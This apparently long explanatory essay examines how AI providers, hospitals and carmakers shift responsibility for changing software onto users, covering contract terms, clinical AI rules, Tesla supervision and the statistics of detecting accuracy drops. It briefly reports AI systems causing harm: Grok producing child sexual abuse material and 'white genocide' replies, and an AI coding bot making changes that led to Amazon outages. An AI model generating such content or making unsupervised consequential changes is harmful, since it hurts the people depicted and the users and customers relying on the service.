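Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive, a contract term may be unfair if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. An annex lists types of terms that may be unfair, and Pandit and colleagues apply three of them to AI services.

One kind of term limits the consumer's rights when a service performs inadequately. The team argues that providers come close to this by disclaiming all assurances and giving no measure of quality that a customer could use to show inadequate performance. Another kind gives the company the sole right to decide whether its service meets the contract. The same lack of information puts the customer at a disadvantage here, as it did when people complained about Claude in August 2025.

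The annex also covers terms that let a company alter a service without a valid reason. Pandit and colleagues expect providers to cite improvements or security as valid reasons, and they suggest asking whether consumers really benefit and whether the provider tells them about the benefit. OpenAI's emergency change to ChatGPT's instructions in April 2025 would surely count as having a valid reason. Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default reasoning effort is harder to classify, since it shortened waits but weakened some answers. A blanket right to change anything without notice allows both changes, as well as changes that help only the provider.

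DeepSeek's terms applied only Chinese law, wherever the customer lived. The researchers call this clause unfair and the others potentially unfair. They also doubt that the providers' terms are in plain and intelligible language, as the directive requires. Five of the six providers spread their terms over several documents, and consumer clauses were mixed with clauses for business customers. The link to Copilot's terms led to a general marketing page.

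The study mentions no court that has adopted this analysis, and it covers only the terms, not advertising or the notices that appear in the products. Claude, Le Chat and ChatGPT had new terms or policies soon afterwards, but a preliminary look suggested that several of the problems remained.

Pandit and colleagues base their recommendations on the gap between the duties users accept and the control they have. They want providers to write separate terms for consumers, describe the features, quality and stability that customers are paying for, and explain how much control each side has over outputs. They ask consumer authorities to investigate whether people can carry out the duties they have accepted, and suggest that lawmakers may need to stop providers from passing liability to customers who cannot control the service. They have submitted their preliminary findings to the European Commission's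 consultation on a planned Digital Fairness Act.

### Copilot and "entertainment purposes only"

In the spring of 2026, people on social media noticed that Microsoft's terms for Copilot included the sentence "Copilot is for entertainment purposes only." Microsoft also warned in the terms that Copilot could make mistakes and told people to use it at their own risk.

Jacobs, in *Microsoft's AI in its own terms*, contrasted the sentence with Microsoft's promotion of Copilot across Windows and its workplace tools. The contrast is fair for the consumer assistant, since the terms covered the Copilot apps and websites, and conversations with Copilot inside other apps. It needs qualifying for the workplace product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, which the terms covered only if a particular app or service adopted them.

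A Microsoft spokesperson told PCMag that the phrase was "legacy language" from when Copilot began as a search companion in Bing. The spokesperson said that it no longer reflected how people used Copilot and that the company would change it in the next update. ITPro's *That language is no longer reflective of how Copilot is used today* confirmed that the idea went back to 2023. Earlier versions of the phrase appear in Microsoft's *Bing Conversational Experiences and Image Creator Terms*.

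| Version of the terms | Products covered | Stated purpose | Warning about advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of Bing's chatbot | Bing's chatbot and image creator | "for entertainment purposes" | Do not use it for advice of any kind |
| Later Copilot terms | Copilot, and for Copilot Pro subscribers also its versions in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook.com | "for entertainment purposes" | Do not use it for advice of any kind |
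| 24 October 2025 | Copilot's consumer apps and websites, and Copilot inside other apps; Microsoft 365 Copilot only where it adopted the terms | "for entertainment purposes only" | Do not rely on it for important advice |

Microsoft's explanation was right about where the phrase came from but incomplete. The company had kept the phrase while the terms covered Copilot in Word and Outlook.com, where people write documents and answer email. In October 2025 it reorganised the terms to make them "clearer and simpler", softened the warning about advice, and added the word "only". In the same document it told users to check information before making decisions, which makes sense only if it expected them to use Copilot for decisions.

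By June 2026 Microsoft was listing the October text among past versions, so a newer version had probably replaced it, but the listing doesn't show whether the newer version kept the phrase. A revised Microsoft Services Agreement, the general contract for the company's consumer products, took effect on 30 September. Microsoft says in its summary of the changes that it renamed the Copilot section and clarified which versions of Copilot the agreement covers.

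The division between consumer and workplace products may not last. The Straits Times' *Microsoft abandons personal AI chatbot race With Copilot reboot* reported that Microsoft was merging its two assistants into one product aimed at corporate customers, announced on 25 September and planned for release over the following weeks. In 2025, someone asking Copilot a personal question could tell from the terms that the entertainment clause applied to her. With a single assistant for home and work, she will need to know which contract governs the account she is using.

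### X's position on Grok's outputs

Making users responsible can have much more serious consequences than it did with Microsoft's disclaimer, which was mostly embarrassing. In January 2026, Ars Technica reported that X had blamed users for child sexual abuse material that Grok generated, and had announced no fixes. Pandit and colleagues cite the report and describe X as holding only users responsible for the outputs.

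A person who deliberately asks for such material is responsible for asking. This is hardly a case of shifted responsibility, because she knows what she is requesting and could choose not to. The problem is the word "only", because even when a user is guilty, the company still decides what Grok will refuse to produce, which filters to apply and how quickly to repair a failure. The people shown in the images are given no output to check.

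X's rule is also a poor fit for Grok's earlier failures. Nobody could reasonably blame users for its "white genocide" replies of May 2025, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change. If the provider accepts that its own changes can cause bad outputs, it can't consistently claim that users are responsible for all of them.

### Warnings that a system can make mistakes

Most people will never see the liability clauses. Treude observes that developers of coding tools rarely explain the duty to verify in the product, and that a programmer may see the terms only when she creates her account. Putting warranty exclusions in capital letters is standard legal practice but is unlikely to help her understand them.

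A shorter warning, usually that the system can make mistakes, can appear where people will notice it. Providers use similar wording in their terms. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs "may not always be accurate", according to ITPro, and xAI tells users not to treat output as their only source of truth. Windows Central's *Microsoft dismisses a trending Bing-era disclaimer* quotes OpenAI's terms, under which people use outputs at their "sole risk".

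These warnings are true, and newcomers who think a chatbot looks up every answer in a database need to hear them. But they contain little information. A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is true whether the chatbot is wrong once in a thousand answers or once in five. It also stays true after an update makes the chatbot worse, so users can't learn from it when to be more careful.

A more useful notice would give the date of the change and what the provider knows about its effects. The provider can always give the date, but even a diligent one may not know all the effects in advance. When Anthropic limited the length of Claude Code's answers, for example, it did not yet know that the limit would make the tool worse at coding.

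It is uncertain whether general disclaimers make people check more. Treude leaves this question to future research, but suggests that disclaimers might make programmers more cautious, while an emphasis on owning the output might give them false confidence. Companies might also respond by assigning the testing to staff who have no time or budget for it. Jacobs argues that warnings remain necessary because people often trust machine output when they should not. That seems right, though many of those people have presumably already seen a warning.

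### Approval prompts

An *agent* is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, such as editing files, running commands or buying things. Its developer can add an *approval prompt*, which pauses the agent before a step until the user gives permission. This is a stronger safeguard than a general warning because it lets the user stop a particular action before it happens.

The contracts go further and cover actions that the system takes for the user. Under Microsoft's October 2025 terms, users who asked Copilot to act for them were "solely responsible for those Actions and any results or consequences". Microsoft tied that responsibility to the original request, so it would extend to steps that the user never saw. Anthropic likewise includes its system's actions among the things that customers use at their own risk. Treude argues that providers treat delegation as ordinary use, so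 that under the contract the result is the user's, however much the agent decided by itself.

An approval prompt lets the user allow or refuse a step, but she also needs to be able to judge it. Suppose a coding agent asks a programmer for permission to install a package, a bundle of code written by someone else. She can see its name and click yes or no. To find out whether it is safe, she would have to examine its code or history, which may take longer than the task she gave the agent. If she approves it and it turns out to be malicious, there will be a record of her consent.

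The number of prompts matters too. In an invented example, the agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. On average, the programmer would see one harmful request every 20 working days, among about a thousand harmless ones. Investigating each request for two minutes would take her an hour and forty minutes a day, so even a careful person might start approving prompts quickly. An update could then make harmful requests more common without changing how the prompt looks.

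Fewer and better prompts would help. Treude proposes that tools distinguish between starting a task, approving a plan, carrying out a change and releasing it, so that people can agree in advance who is responsible for each. Tools could also record the agent's instructions, actions and model version, and call for closer review of riskier changes. A programmer could then see that a faulty edit came from a different model than an earlier good one, though she would still need time to read the record. These are proposals for research, and Treude does not test them.

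Jacobs mentions at least two outages at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, in which engineers had let an AI coding bot make changes without enough oversight. Amazon later described the incidents as user error rather than AI failure. That description doesn't explain why one user's approval was enough to cause an outage. Although the engineers may well have been careless, Amazon employed them and ran the systems they were changing, so it could have required a second person to review the bot's changes.

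### The providers' defence

Providers have good reasons for some of these terms. Nobody can test in advance everything that people will ask a general-purpose chatbot to do, and no company can promise that every answer about every country's housing law will be correct. The company doesn't know when a tenant is about to send a letter to her landlord, but the tenant knows what is at stake and can look up the rule. Since the chatbot will sometimes be wrong, it is better to warn her than to let her assume it is always right.

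The critics accept part of this. Pandit and colleagues agree that users could fairly be responsible for what they put into a service, and Treude thinks the usual allocation of responsibility made sense when the programmer did most of the work and the tool only completed her lines of code. Pandit and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that providers who disclaim all guarantees of quality must either have a poor service or be avoiding their legal responsibilities. A provider may have a good service and still be unable to guarantee it for uses it doesn't know about.

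But this defence applies to errors that the provider could not have anticipated. It doesn't justify changing the service without telling anyone. OpenAI or Microsoft can announce an update without knowing what each customer is doing, and can run the old and new versions on the same set of questions before releasing it.

The defence is also weaker for uses a company advertises. Pandit and colleagues note that providers present their services as general-purpose tools while promoting them for specific tasks, and that EU consumer law takes advertised uses into account. If a company sells an assistant for summarising email, it has already thought of that use and can test each new version on it.

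## Clinicians and drivers made supervisors of changing software

A chatbot's customer becomes responsible for checking its answers when she accepts the provider's terms. A hospital clinician normally has no contract with the company that makes her software, but she has a duty to check it because her job makes her responsible for decisions about her patients, and the software now contributes to those decisions. Similarly, the person in the driving seat is usually responsible for the car even while software is steering it.

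In medicine, a hospital stands between the developer and the end user. It has its own duties when the software changes, and it relies on its clinicians to use the software properly and report problems.

### NHS hospitals and their suppliers' updates

British medical device law places the main duty on the developer. According to *Managing changes to medical devices after adoption*, guidance from the UK medicines and devices regulator (MHRA), the developer must keep a device safe through any change and restore its performance if it drops. A hospital that only uses the device has no duties under this law when the device changes.

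But hospitals in England and Wales must also follow DCB0160, a standard for managing clinical risk. The NHS AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Monitoring the safety and effectiveness of digital technologies (real-world monitoring)* tells "adopters" (deployers) that they are responsible for assessing the impact of a developer's changes. They should also monitor the software continuously for drift, a gradual loss of accuracy. Together the two pages divide the work roughly as follows.

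| Event | Developer's task | Hospital's task |
|---|---|---|
| The developer changes the device | Keep it safe, and seek new approval for some changes, such as a new purpose | Assess the effect, and consider repeating the clinical safety evaluation if the change is significant |
| The hospital changes its own systems or patients | Make sure the device still works safely | Tell the developer |
| Performance falls | Bring it back to an acceptable level | Report the problem and supply data for the investigation |

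A manager who read both pages might be unsure how much the law requires. The MHRA labels its page as best practice that is "not legally required", while the NHS service labels its own as legally required. The labels differ mainly because the hospital's duty comes from the risk standard, not from device law.

The division makes sense when the hospital makes the change. The MHRA's example is a hospital that plans to update the operating system a device runs on. The hospital knows the date of the update, so it gives notice to the developer, who knows the device and therefore tests and adjusts it before anyone uses it on the new system.

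A new model built by the developer is harder for a hospital to assess. The MHRA expects hospitals to send developers routine data on outcomes and performance, but neither page promises hospitals a comparison of the old and new versions. A hospital that wants one should probably require it in its agreement with the developer. Otherwise it may have to judge the new version by what happens to its own patients after the switch.

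The NHS service also warns hospitals not to assume that the developer will be fully liable if a patient is harmed, because the question is unsettled. A hospital could face legal action under the Equality Act if a drifting model treated some groups of patients worse than others.

### The American rule on discrimination by decision tools

In the United States, a federal rule gives hospitals a narrower duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which range from paper flowcharts to AI models.

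Under the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a hospital also has an "ongoing duty" to make reasonable efforts to find out which of its tools use inputs that measure one of the protected characteristics. It must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to health organisations, describes this as a duty on "users", meaning hospitals, insurers and other organisations, not individual clinicians. The office explains that other agencies regulate the tools, while it regulates how organisations use them.

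The word "ongoing" matters when software changes. An update could add a patient's age to a model that had ignored it, so a hospital that checked the model in January could not rely on that check in June. The office suggests that hospitals ask vendors which inputs their tools use. If a vendor won't say, the hospital's IT staff could test a tool before using it to see whether its output varies with a characteristic such as sex.

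If the staff enter the same invented patient twice, once as a man and once as a woman, and the sepsis score changes, they know that the model takes sex into account, which may be medically justified. To find out whether the model is less accurate for women, they would need the scores and outcomes of many real patients.

The office judges each hospital's efforts case by case. It may consider the hospital's size and resources, what information was available at the time, whether the hospital had altered the tool, and whether it had a process for evaluating its tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would likely have to do more than a small provider. *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide for health organisations by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, notes that a hospital's liability under the rule does not depend on the developer's.

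The duties to identify and reduce risks took effect on 1 May 2025. That October, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, but not the provisions on decision tools. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed in June that the rest of the rule remained in force. It is less certain how strictly the government will enforce the rule, because HHS has decided that its regulations under a related civil rights law went too far in covering discriminatory effects as well as intentional discrimination, and most problems that an update might cause would be unintentional.

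Even with strict enforcement, the rule would cover only part of the problem. If an update made a sepsis model equally worse for every patient, the hospital would not have broken any rule against discrimination. The duty to identify risky tools also applies only to tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic. A model could omit race and still work badly for one racial group because it relied on something correlated with race. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have no specific duty to identify that model.

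### Whether hospitals can do the checking

Hospitals are better placed than individual clinicians to check changing software, because they have records of patients' outcomes and can suspend a tool, as the University of Michigan's hospital did with its sepsis alerts. But that hospital had a committee for clinical AI, which many smaller hospitals may lack.

In *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, law professor Price (2026) argues that errors by medical AI often go unnoticed and that a hospital that does notice one has no obvious way to tell others. Someone might report an obvious AI error to the FDA if it injures a patient, but nobody is likely to report that a model works less well for one group of patients or that its alerts arrive at a useless moment in the working day.

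Price doesn't estimate the number of unnoticed errors, which are difficult to count, but he does report figures on what developers disclose. In a study of 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024, fewer than one in three came with results broken down by sex, fewer than a quarter by age, and almost none by race or ethnicity. A hospital that follows the civil rights office's advice and asks its vendor about these groups may therefore be asking for figures that the vendor has never published, and perhaps never calculated.

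The hospital still needs to check the software itself, because some faults appear only when staff use it. Price cites a study of safety reports to the FDA in which most reports concerned technical faults, but problems with human use or workflow were four times as likely to harm patients. An alert that is useful in a large teaching hospital might be a nuisance on a small ward with nobody free to respond. A developer could miss this even after testing the model thoroughly on stored records.

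Small hospitals have the most difficulty checking these tools. Price explains that developers can collect training data more easily from well-funded academic centres than from small rural ones, so dataset shift is a bigger risk in rural hospitals. A rural hospital is therefore more likely to need a local check and less able to do one. The civil rights office's allowance for size is fair to hospitals that lack the staff to check, but it gives their patients a weaker safeguard against a tool that may suit them less well. The developer could reduce this problem by testing each new version on records from small hospitals before releasing it to them.

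### How the duty reaches the clinician

The hospital may assess an update once, but the clinician sees the software's output with every patient. *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual arrangement, in which software analyses the patient's electronic data and makes a recommendation, such as starting insulin for diabetes. The clinician considers the recommendation together with her examination of the patient and their conversation, then accepts it or makes a different decision.

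In its guidance, NHS England requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and warns that they may be legally accountable for a decision that AI has influenced. Lawton and colleagues point out that vendors also benefit from this arrangement. Approval rules make it cheaper and quicker to bring a product to market as support for a clinician than as a diagnostic system, which may be part of the reason clinicians are given the final decision.

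Lawton and colleagues call a clinician a *liability sink* if she absorbs the legal liability for a recommendation over which she had little influence, much as a heat sink draws unwanted heat away from a machine. She may not know, for instance, that its training data makes the diabetes software less accurate for patients from some ethnic backgrounds. The recommendation can also make her doubt her own judgement, so the final decision is less independent than it appears.

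They use English law to explain why the clinician would be the one to face a claim. A patient who sues the software company must prove a defect in a complicated product, which is slow and expensive. It is easier to show that a clinician was negligent, and the hospital that employs her then has to pay. This protects her savings but not her reputation, because the claim succeeds only if she was at fault.

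Updates make it harder to hold the company liable. According to Lawton and colleagues, courts applying English product liability law judge whether a product was defective when it was supplied, so they do not consider later updates or learning. Software supplied without hardware seems to fall outside the regime. If a bad update arrived a year after the hospital bought the system, the patient would have even more reason to bring a claim against the clinician.

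Lawton and colleagues make a legal argument about what could happen, and they cite no case in which a court has treated a clinician this way. One of them, the head of clinical AI at a Bradford hospital trust, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" under competing interests.

Medical Protection, a not-for-profit organisation that protects doctors and other health professionals, raises the same concern in *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026), which warns that a doctor could be held wholly liable for following a wrong suggestion. Medical Protection also says, in a passage quoted by the intellectual property firm Marks & Clerk, that a doctor who rejects an appropriate suggestion could face allegations of negligence if the patient does badly. The warning deserves attention, but it isn't independent support for Lawton's team. It appeared after a white paper from the MPS Foundation and two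 institutions where members of that team work, and Medical Protection has an interest in limiting doctors' liability.

Shefali Patil, a management researcher quoted by Medical Economics (2025), says that AI is forcing physicians "to flawlessly interpret technology even its creators can't fully explain". Negligence law requires reasonable care, not perfection, so "flawlessly" overstates the legal duty. But reasonable care is hard to define when the clinician can't know whether the latest update made the software better or worse.

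### Monitoring that nobody has assigned

A hospital can also leave clinicians with a monitoring job that nobody has formally assigned them. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) examines this through a tool that predicts whether patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The tool's developers intend it for clinics but had not yet deployed it, so the paper describes risks to plan for rather than observed events.

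If an organisation does not specify who will monitor the tool, people may expect clinicians to do it because they work closest to it. Kaas and colleagues consider this potentially unfair for two reasons. A clinician may have no access to figures on the tool's overall performance, so she can't tell whether it has drifted and needs an update. Monitoring the tool may also distract her from diagnosing her patient.

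Kaas and colleagues think it can sometimes be acceptable to give clinicians the job of monitoring an AI tool. A hospital could pay them for it or relieve them of other duties so that they have time. It would also need evidence that they can do it reliably. The researchers want organisations to record all this in an *assurance case*, a structured argument in which a broad claim, such as "this tool is fair", rests on narrower claims and finally on evidence.

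Extra pay and time would not be enough for a clinician to check the tool, because she would also need its past predictions and the patients' outcomes. If the hospital gave her those records and the authority to suspend the tool, she would have a different job from her bedside work, and the hospital could reasonably hold her responsible for doing it.

The same assurance case should settle who can start an update and how far performance must fall before they do. Kaas and colleagues also ask whether an employer would punish a clinician who disagreed with the tool and turned out to be wrong, or even one who turned out to be right. A clinician who doesn't know may follow the tool because that is easier to defend.

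### Developers and clinicians on who is responsible

The people involved do not agree on who should be accountable for these systems. In *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives*, Benda, Desai and colleagues (2025) interviewed people about a tool their team had built to predict postpartum depression. The tool recommends referring a patient to mental health services if her estimated risk is above 30 per cent. The abstract lists 18 patients, eight health professionals and eight developers, or 34 people, but the results section gives a total of 36.

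One developer reasoned that the clinician makes an informed decision, so the clinic is liable for it as it would be for any other misdiagnosis. A health professional said that if a clinic introduced such a tool, somebody had to have ownership of it and somebody had to interpret the results for patients.

The developer's argument depends on the clinician's decision being "informed". Users told the researchers they needed to know how accurate the tool was and which factors had raised a patient's risk. If an update changes the tool's accuracy and nobody publishes new figures, the clinician's decision is less informed than before, but by the developer's reasoning the clinic is just as liable.

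The same developer did want a well-informed party to decide whether and how to use such tools, and to stay up to date on how well they work in patient care. The health professional asked for something similar. The two seem to disagree less about whether monitoring is necessary than about who should be liable when it fails.

Patients mostly wanted health professionals to explain the results, but the professionals did not always feel they had the time or training to do so. One professional asked how much time it would take to explain an alert on top of dealing with it. Some patients were content to let professionals judge whether the AI was safe, and one said that if a score appeared in the patient portal, "I'm thinking that it's accurate for me."

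This patient was relying on the clinic to have checked the score. The clinician may assume that the hospital has checked it, and the hospital may assume that the developer has. Each assumption is reasonable, but if everyone makes one, nobody may end up testing the new version on patients like this one.

Most participants thought that no single person or organisation could be responsible and that responsibility needed to be shared in some form. A preprint based on so few interviews can't show how common that view is. Sharing also creates the problem that Kaas and colleagues describe unless someone decides who does each task. In a submission to the MHRA, BCS, the UK's professional body for computing, makes the more specific proposal that responsibility should follow the control and knowledge that manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians have at each stage.

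### The driver as supervisor

Tesla's driver-assistance software can steer, accelerate and brake, but a person in the driving seat must supervise it. The company sends new versions of its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), to customers' cars over the internet, so the software a driver supervises can change from one day to the next.

Drivers usually have no organisation equivalent to the clinician's hospital. A private motorist has no safety committee to try an update first, no record of how other cars behaved, and no colleague who has been watching the figures, so the duty to supervise passes directly from the company to the driver.

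Lawton and colleagues compare a clinician with a driver who turns on a self-driving mode, who typically has to agree to take back control immediately when required. They report that in many Tesla collisions, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 metres in one second, so the driver would barely have time to react, let alone steer around an obstacle. They nevertheless think the driver would probably be liable in a country such as the UK, where liability for road accidents depends on fault.

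How far this evidence supports them depends on what the driver had agreed to do. If her job was only to take over when the car asked, less than a second's notice made it impossible. If she had agreed to watch the road throughout, she should not have been waiting for the car to ask, and she might have seen the danger much earlier. A handover that late is useless as a safeguard, so the arrangement depends entirely on her paying attention the whole time. The timing of the handover doesn't show what she could see or whether she was looking.

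An update can make even an attentive driver's job harder. A driver may know, for example, that her car always starts slowing about 100 metres before a particular roundabout. After an overnight update, it doesn't start slowing until 60 metres. When the car doesn't slow at the usual place, she can't tell whether the new version brakes later by design or has failed to detect the roundabout. She can brake every time the car does something unfamiliar, which is safe enough but means she gets little benefit from the software. If she waits to find out, she loses the time she would need to correct a real mistake.

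A driver can see most failures as they happen and can brake, but she may have only a moment to do it. A clinician looking at a sepsis score may have several minutes to respond, but a wrong score looks much like a right one, and she might not learn that it was wrong until the patient gets worse.

### What the person still adds

Clinicians and drivers should keep supervising the software. A clinician, for example, knows things that never reach it. In Lawton and colleagues' example, the software might correctly infer from coded data that a diabetic patient should start insulin, but the clinician may choose differently after hearing about the patient's circumstances and wishes. A better model would not help if nobody had entered that information.

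Clinicians can also correct for a known fault. Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, can give falsely high readings for patients with darker skin. The HHS Office for Civil Rights suggests that hospitals tell their staff about the problem and train them to look for other signs of respiratory distress. This is a fair use of a clinician's judgement, because the hospital tells her what the fault is and what to look for. She would not have that information after an unexplained software update.

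Other faults need an organisation to act. An older formula for estimating kidney function gave different results depending on whether staff had recorded the patient as Black, which led to fewer referrals to specialists. A clinician could allow for this one patient at a time, but a hospital could replace the formula for everyone, as the civil rights office suggested. Fierce Healthcare reported that commenters on the rule had also pointed out that staff cannot always override a bad algorithm.

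Drivers have similar advantages over their software. A driver may understand that a police officer is waving traffic into the opposite lane, or that a child might be following a ball that rolls into the street. If the car does the wrong thing, she is the only person who can stop it in time. She is an imperfect supervisor, but removing her before the software can drive safely without her would make the car more dangerous.

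Lawton and colleagues would prefer to keep the clinician but change what the software provides. A diabetes system could predict how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests or risk of a heart attack, instead of recommending insulin. The clinician and patient would then discuss the options and decide together. Lawton and colleagues believe that clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for a decision made this way, because they would understand it and have a real choice.

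This would probably improve the decision and would reduce the pressure to accept or reject a single answer, but it does not solve the problem of updates. If a new version underestimated the risk of a heart attack, the clinician would be no more able to detect the error in a prediction than in a recommendation. Lawton and colleagues accept that defective information would remain a problem under their design. They want product liability law to deal with it, which would require the UK to extend that law to software.

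## How many cases a user needs to notice a drop in performance

A clinician could in principle detect a harmful update without the developer's help by recording how often the software turns out to be right. But the software's accuracy varies by chance from week to week, so she needs enough cases to tell a real decline from bad luck. Collecting enough to detect a moderate decline takes one person many months.

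### The calculation

This example and its figures are invented. Suppose the sepsis software gives a yes-or-no warning and has been correct for 95 per cent of patients. After an update, it is correct for only 90 per cent.

We write p₀ for the old accuracy, p₁ for the new accuracy and n for the number of patients. The accuracy the clinician observes varies around the true accuracy p with a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as n grows. She needs to choose an alarm level, an observed accuracy low enough for her to conclude that something has changed.

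She wants few false alarms. If nothing has changed, her result should fall below the alarm level only 5 per cent of the time, which puts the level z_a = 1.645 standard deviations below p₀. (This is a one-sided test, because she is looking only for a decline.) She also wants an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real decline, which statisticians call the test's *power*. For that, the alarm level must be z_b = 0.842 standard deviations above p₁. Both requirements hold when

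p₀ − z_a √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n) = p₁ + z_b √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n)

Solving for n gives

n = [z_a √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_b √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

*Sample sizes required*, in the engineering handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the same formula for defective goods. The formula gives the same sample size whether one counts errors or correct answers, because p(1 − p) is the same for 5 per cent as for 95.

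For the sepsis software, n = [1.645 × 0.218 + 0.842 × 0.3]² / 0.05², which is about 150 patients. Among them, the clinician would expect seven or eight errors if nothing had changed and 15 if accuracy had fallen to 90 per cent. She would raise the alarm at about 12 errors.

The formula uses a smooth curve to approximate the number of errors, which can only be a whole number. NIST suggests using this approximation only if one expects at least five errors and five correct results, and the example meets this condition with 7.5 expected errors. A standard correction for the approximation adds 1/(p₀ − p₁), or 20 patients, for a total of about 170.

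The clinician would still miss one in five real declines of this size. She must also know the old accuracy, which the clinician in the opening example did not. If she had to estimate it from her own records, she would need about 340 patients from each version of the software, based on the two-sample version of the calculation.

### One clinician or two hundred

If the clinician learns five outcomes a week, she needs 30 weeks to collect 150. A deployer that pools the records of 200 such clinicians receives 1,000 outcomes a week and collects 150 in about a day. Smaller declines take much longer to detect, because the formula divides by the square of the difference.

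| Fall in accuracy | Outcomes needed | One clinician | 200 clinicians pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% to 90% | 150 | 30 weeks | 1 day |
| 95% to 93% | 820 | 3 years | 6 days |
| 95% to 94% | 3,120 | 12 years | 3 weeks |

A drop in performance is even harder to notice when the condition is rare. Suppose the update only makes the software miss more cases, so that it catches 90 per cent of patients with a condition instead of 95 per cent. Only patients who have the condition can reveal this drop. If 2 per cent of patients have it, finding 150 of them takes about 7,500 patients. The clinician would need almost 29 years to see that many, while the deployer would need seven or eight weeks.

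Clinicians can still notice obvious faults quickly, as the Michigan nurses did. The calculation applies when a system makes its usual kinds of error more often, so that no single error shows that anything has changed.

Pooling works best when everyone uses the same version of the software on similar patients. If each hospital's copy has learned from its own data, a combined figure averages several different systems and could hide a serious decline at one hospital. The deployer therefore needs to record where each result came from. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends registries that record the model's performance along with details of the examination and the patient. The societies prefer registries to occasional re-evaluation, partly because they can reveal local causes of a decline as they occur.

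### Why a real count takes longer

The calculation assumes that the outcomes arrive promptly and are correct. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that they are often late, expensive or unavailable. If each outcome takes six weeks to confirm, the deployer with 200 clinicians still sees enough patients in a day to detect the drop, but it must wait six weeks for their outcomes. Some outcomes never arrive, and those may be the ones that matter most. For example, a patient whose sepsis the software missed might go to a different hospital when she gets worse.

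Automation can also remove the information users need to notice a drop in performance. Radiology departments run discrepancy audits, in which radiologists review earlier reports for errors. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, departments lose this check when AI reports X-rays without a radiologist. Reports of harm are a poor substitute because staff report few incidents with medical devices. The paper suggests having radiologists review a random selection of the X-rays that the AI called normal, which would give departments new outcomes to count.

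Another option is to monitor signals that are available immediately, instead of outcomes. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform at two NHS trusts that processed chest X-rays locally and shared only aggregated results. It checked whether the images looked unusual, whether two commercial AI tools reported each finding more or less often than expected, and how often human readers accepted the output. These signals are weak evidence of accuracy. For example, a tool could report collapsed lungs as often as before and still be wrong about which patients have them.

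The platform ran successfully, but neither vendor updated its model during the study, so Luis and colleagues could not show that the platform would catch a bad update. They have results on images and AI outputs from just one trust, because the platform kept raw data for only 30 days and they tried to extract the other trust's data too late. Some of the team work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

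#### Treatment changes the outcomes

Successful treatment can distort both a count of errors and what a model learns from the results. If antibiotics prevent sepsis after a correct warning, a simple count includes that warning as a false alarm. Accuracy could therefore appear to fall because clinicians had become better at responding to warnings.

Counting only patients who received no extra treatment can also mislead, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. These patients are mostly those the software rated low-risk, and the mix changes as clinicians' trust in the software rises or falls. The group's overall error rate can therefore change even if the software stays the same.

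Feng and colleagues propose comparing, over time, untreated patients who have the same predicted risk. If 10 per cent of untreated patients with a score of 10 per cent used to develop the condition and now 20 per cent do, the score has probably become less reliable. This works if, among patients with the same score, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. It can also work if the two are related, as long as the resulting bias stays constant.

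Clinicians cannot easily verify either condition. Also, if they treat almost everyone with a high score, few untreated patients remain for comparison. Feng and colleagues used simulations to study how this can delay the detection of a drop in performance when clinicians trust a model too much.

#### Small groups and frequent updates

An update may harm only some patients. Suppose accuracy falls from 95 to 90 per cent in a group that makes up a tenth of all patients and stays at 95 per cent for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls only to 94.5 per cent, and by the same formula a user would need about 12,000 patients to notice. A user who tracked the group separately would need about 150 patients from it, or about 1,500 patients in all. The clinician would take nearly six years to collect outcomes for 1,500 patients, and the deployer about a week and a half.

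Separate counts make false alarms more likely, though. A deployer that tests ten unrelated groups, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. It can set a stricter alarm level for each group, but then it needs more patients.

The clinician may also run out of time. If the company updates the software every 13 weeks, she collects only 65 outcomes per version, which gives her a roughly even chance of noticing a fall from 95 to 90 per cent. She could continue the count across versions, but a bad version followed by a good one would look like a single mediocre one. Checking the running total every week and stopping at the first bad stretch would raise the false alarm rate far above 5 per cent. Deployers can use control charts, which allow for repeated checks.

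### Detecting changes in hosted language models

Unlike the clinician, people who use hosted language models can send a model the same request many times and compare today's replies with last month's. They don't need to know the right answer, so they don't have to wait for outcomes.

These tests usually use an *API*, a connection through which one program sends requests to another. Each model offered through an API has its own address, called an *endpoint*. A programmer can automate the requests, but someone using only a chatbot's app usually can't. A programmer who tests through the API may still miss a change that a company makes only in its own app, such as a new system prompt.

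### Log-probability tracking

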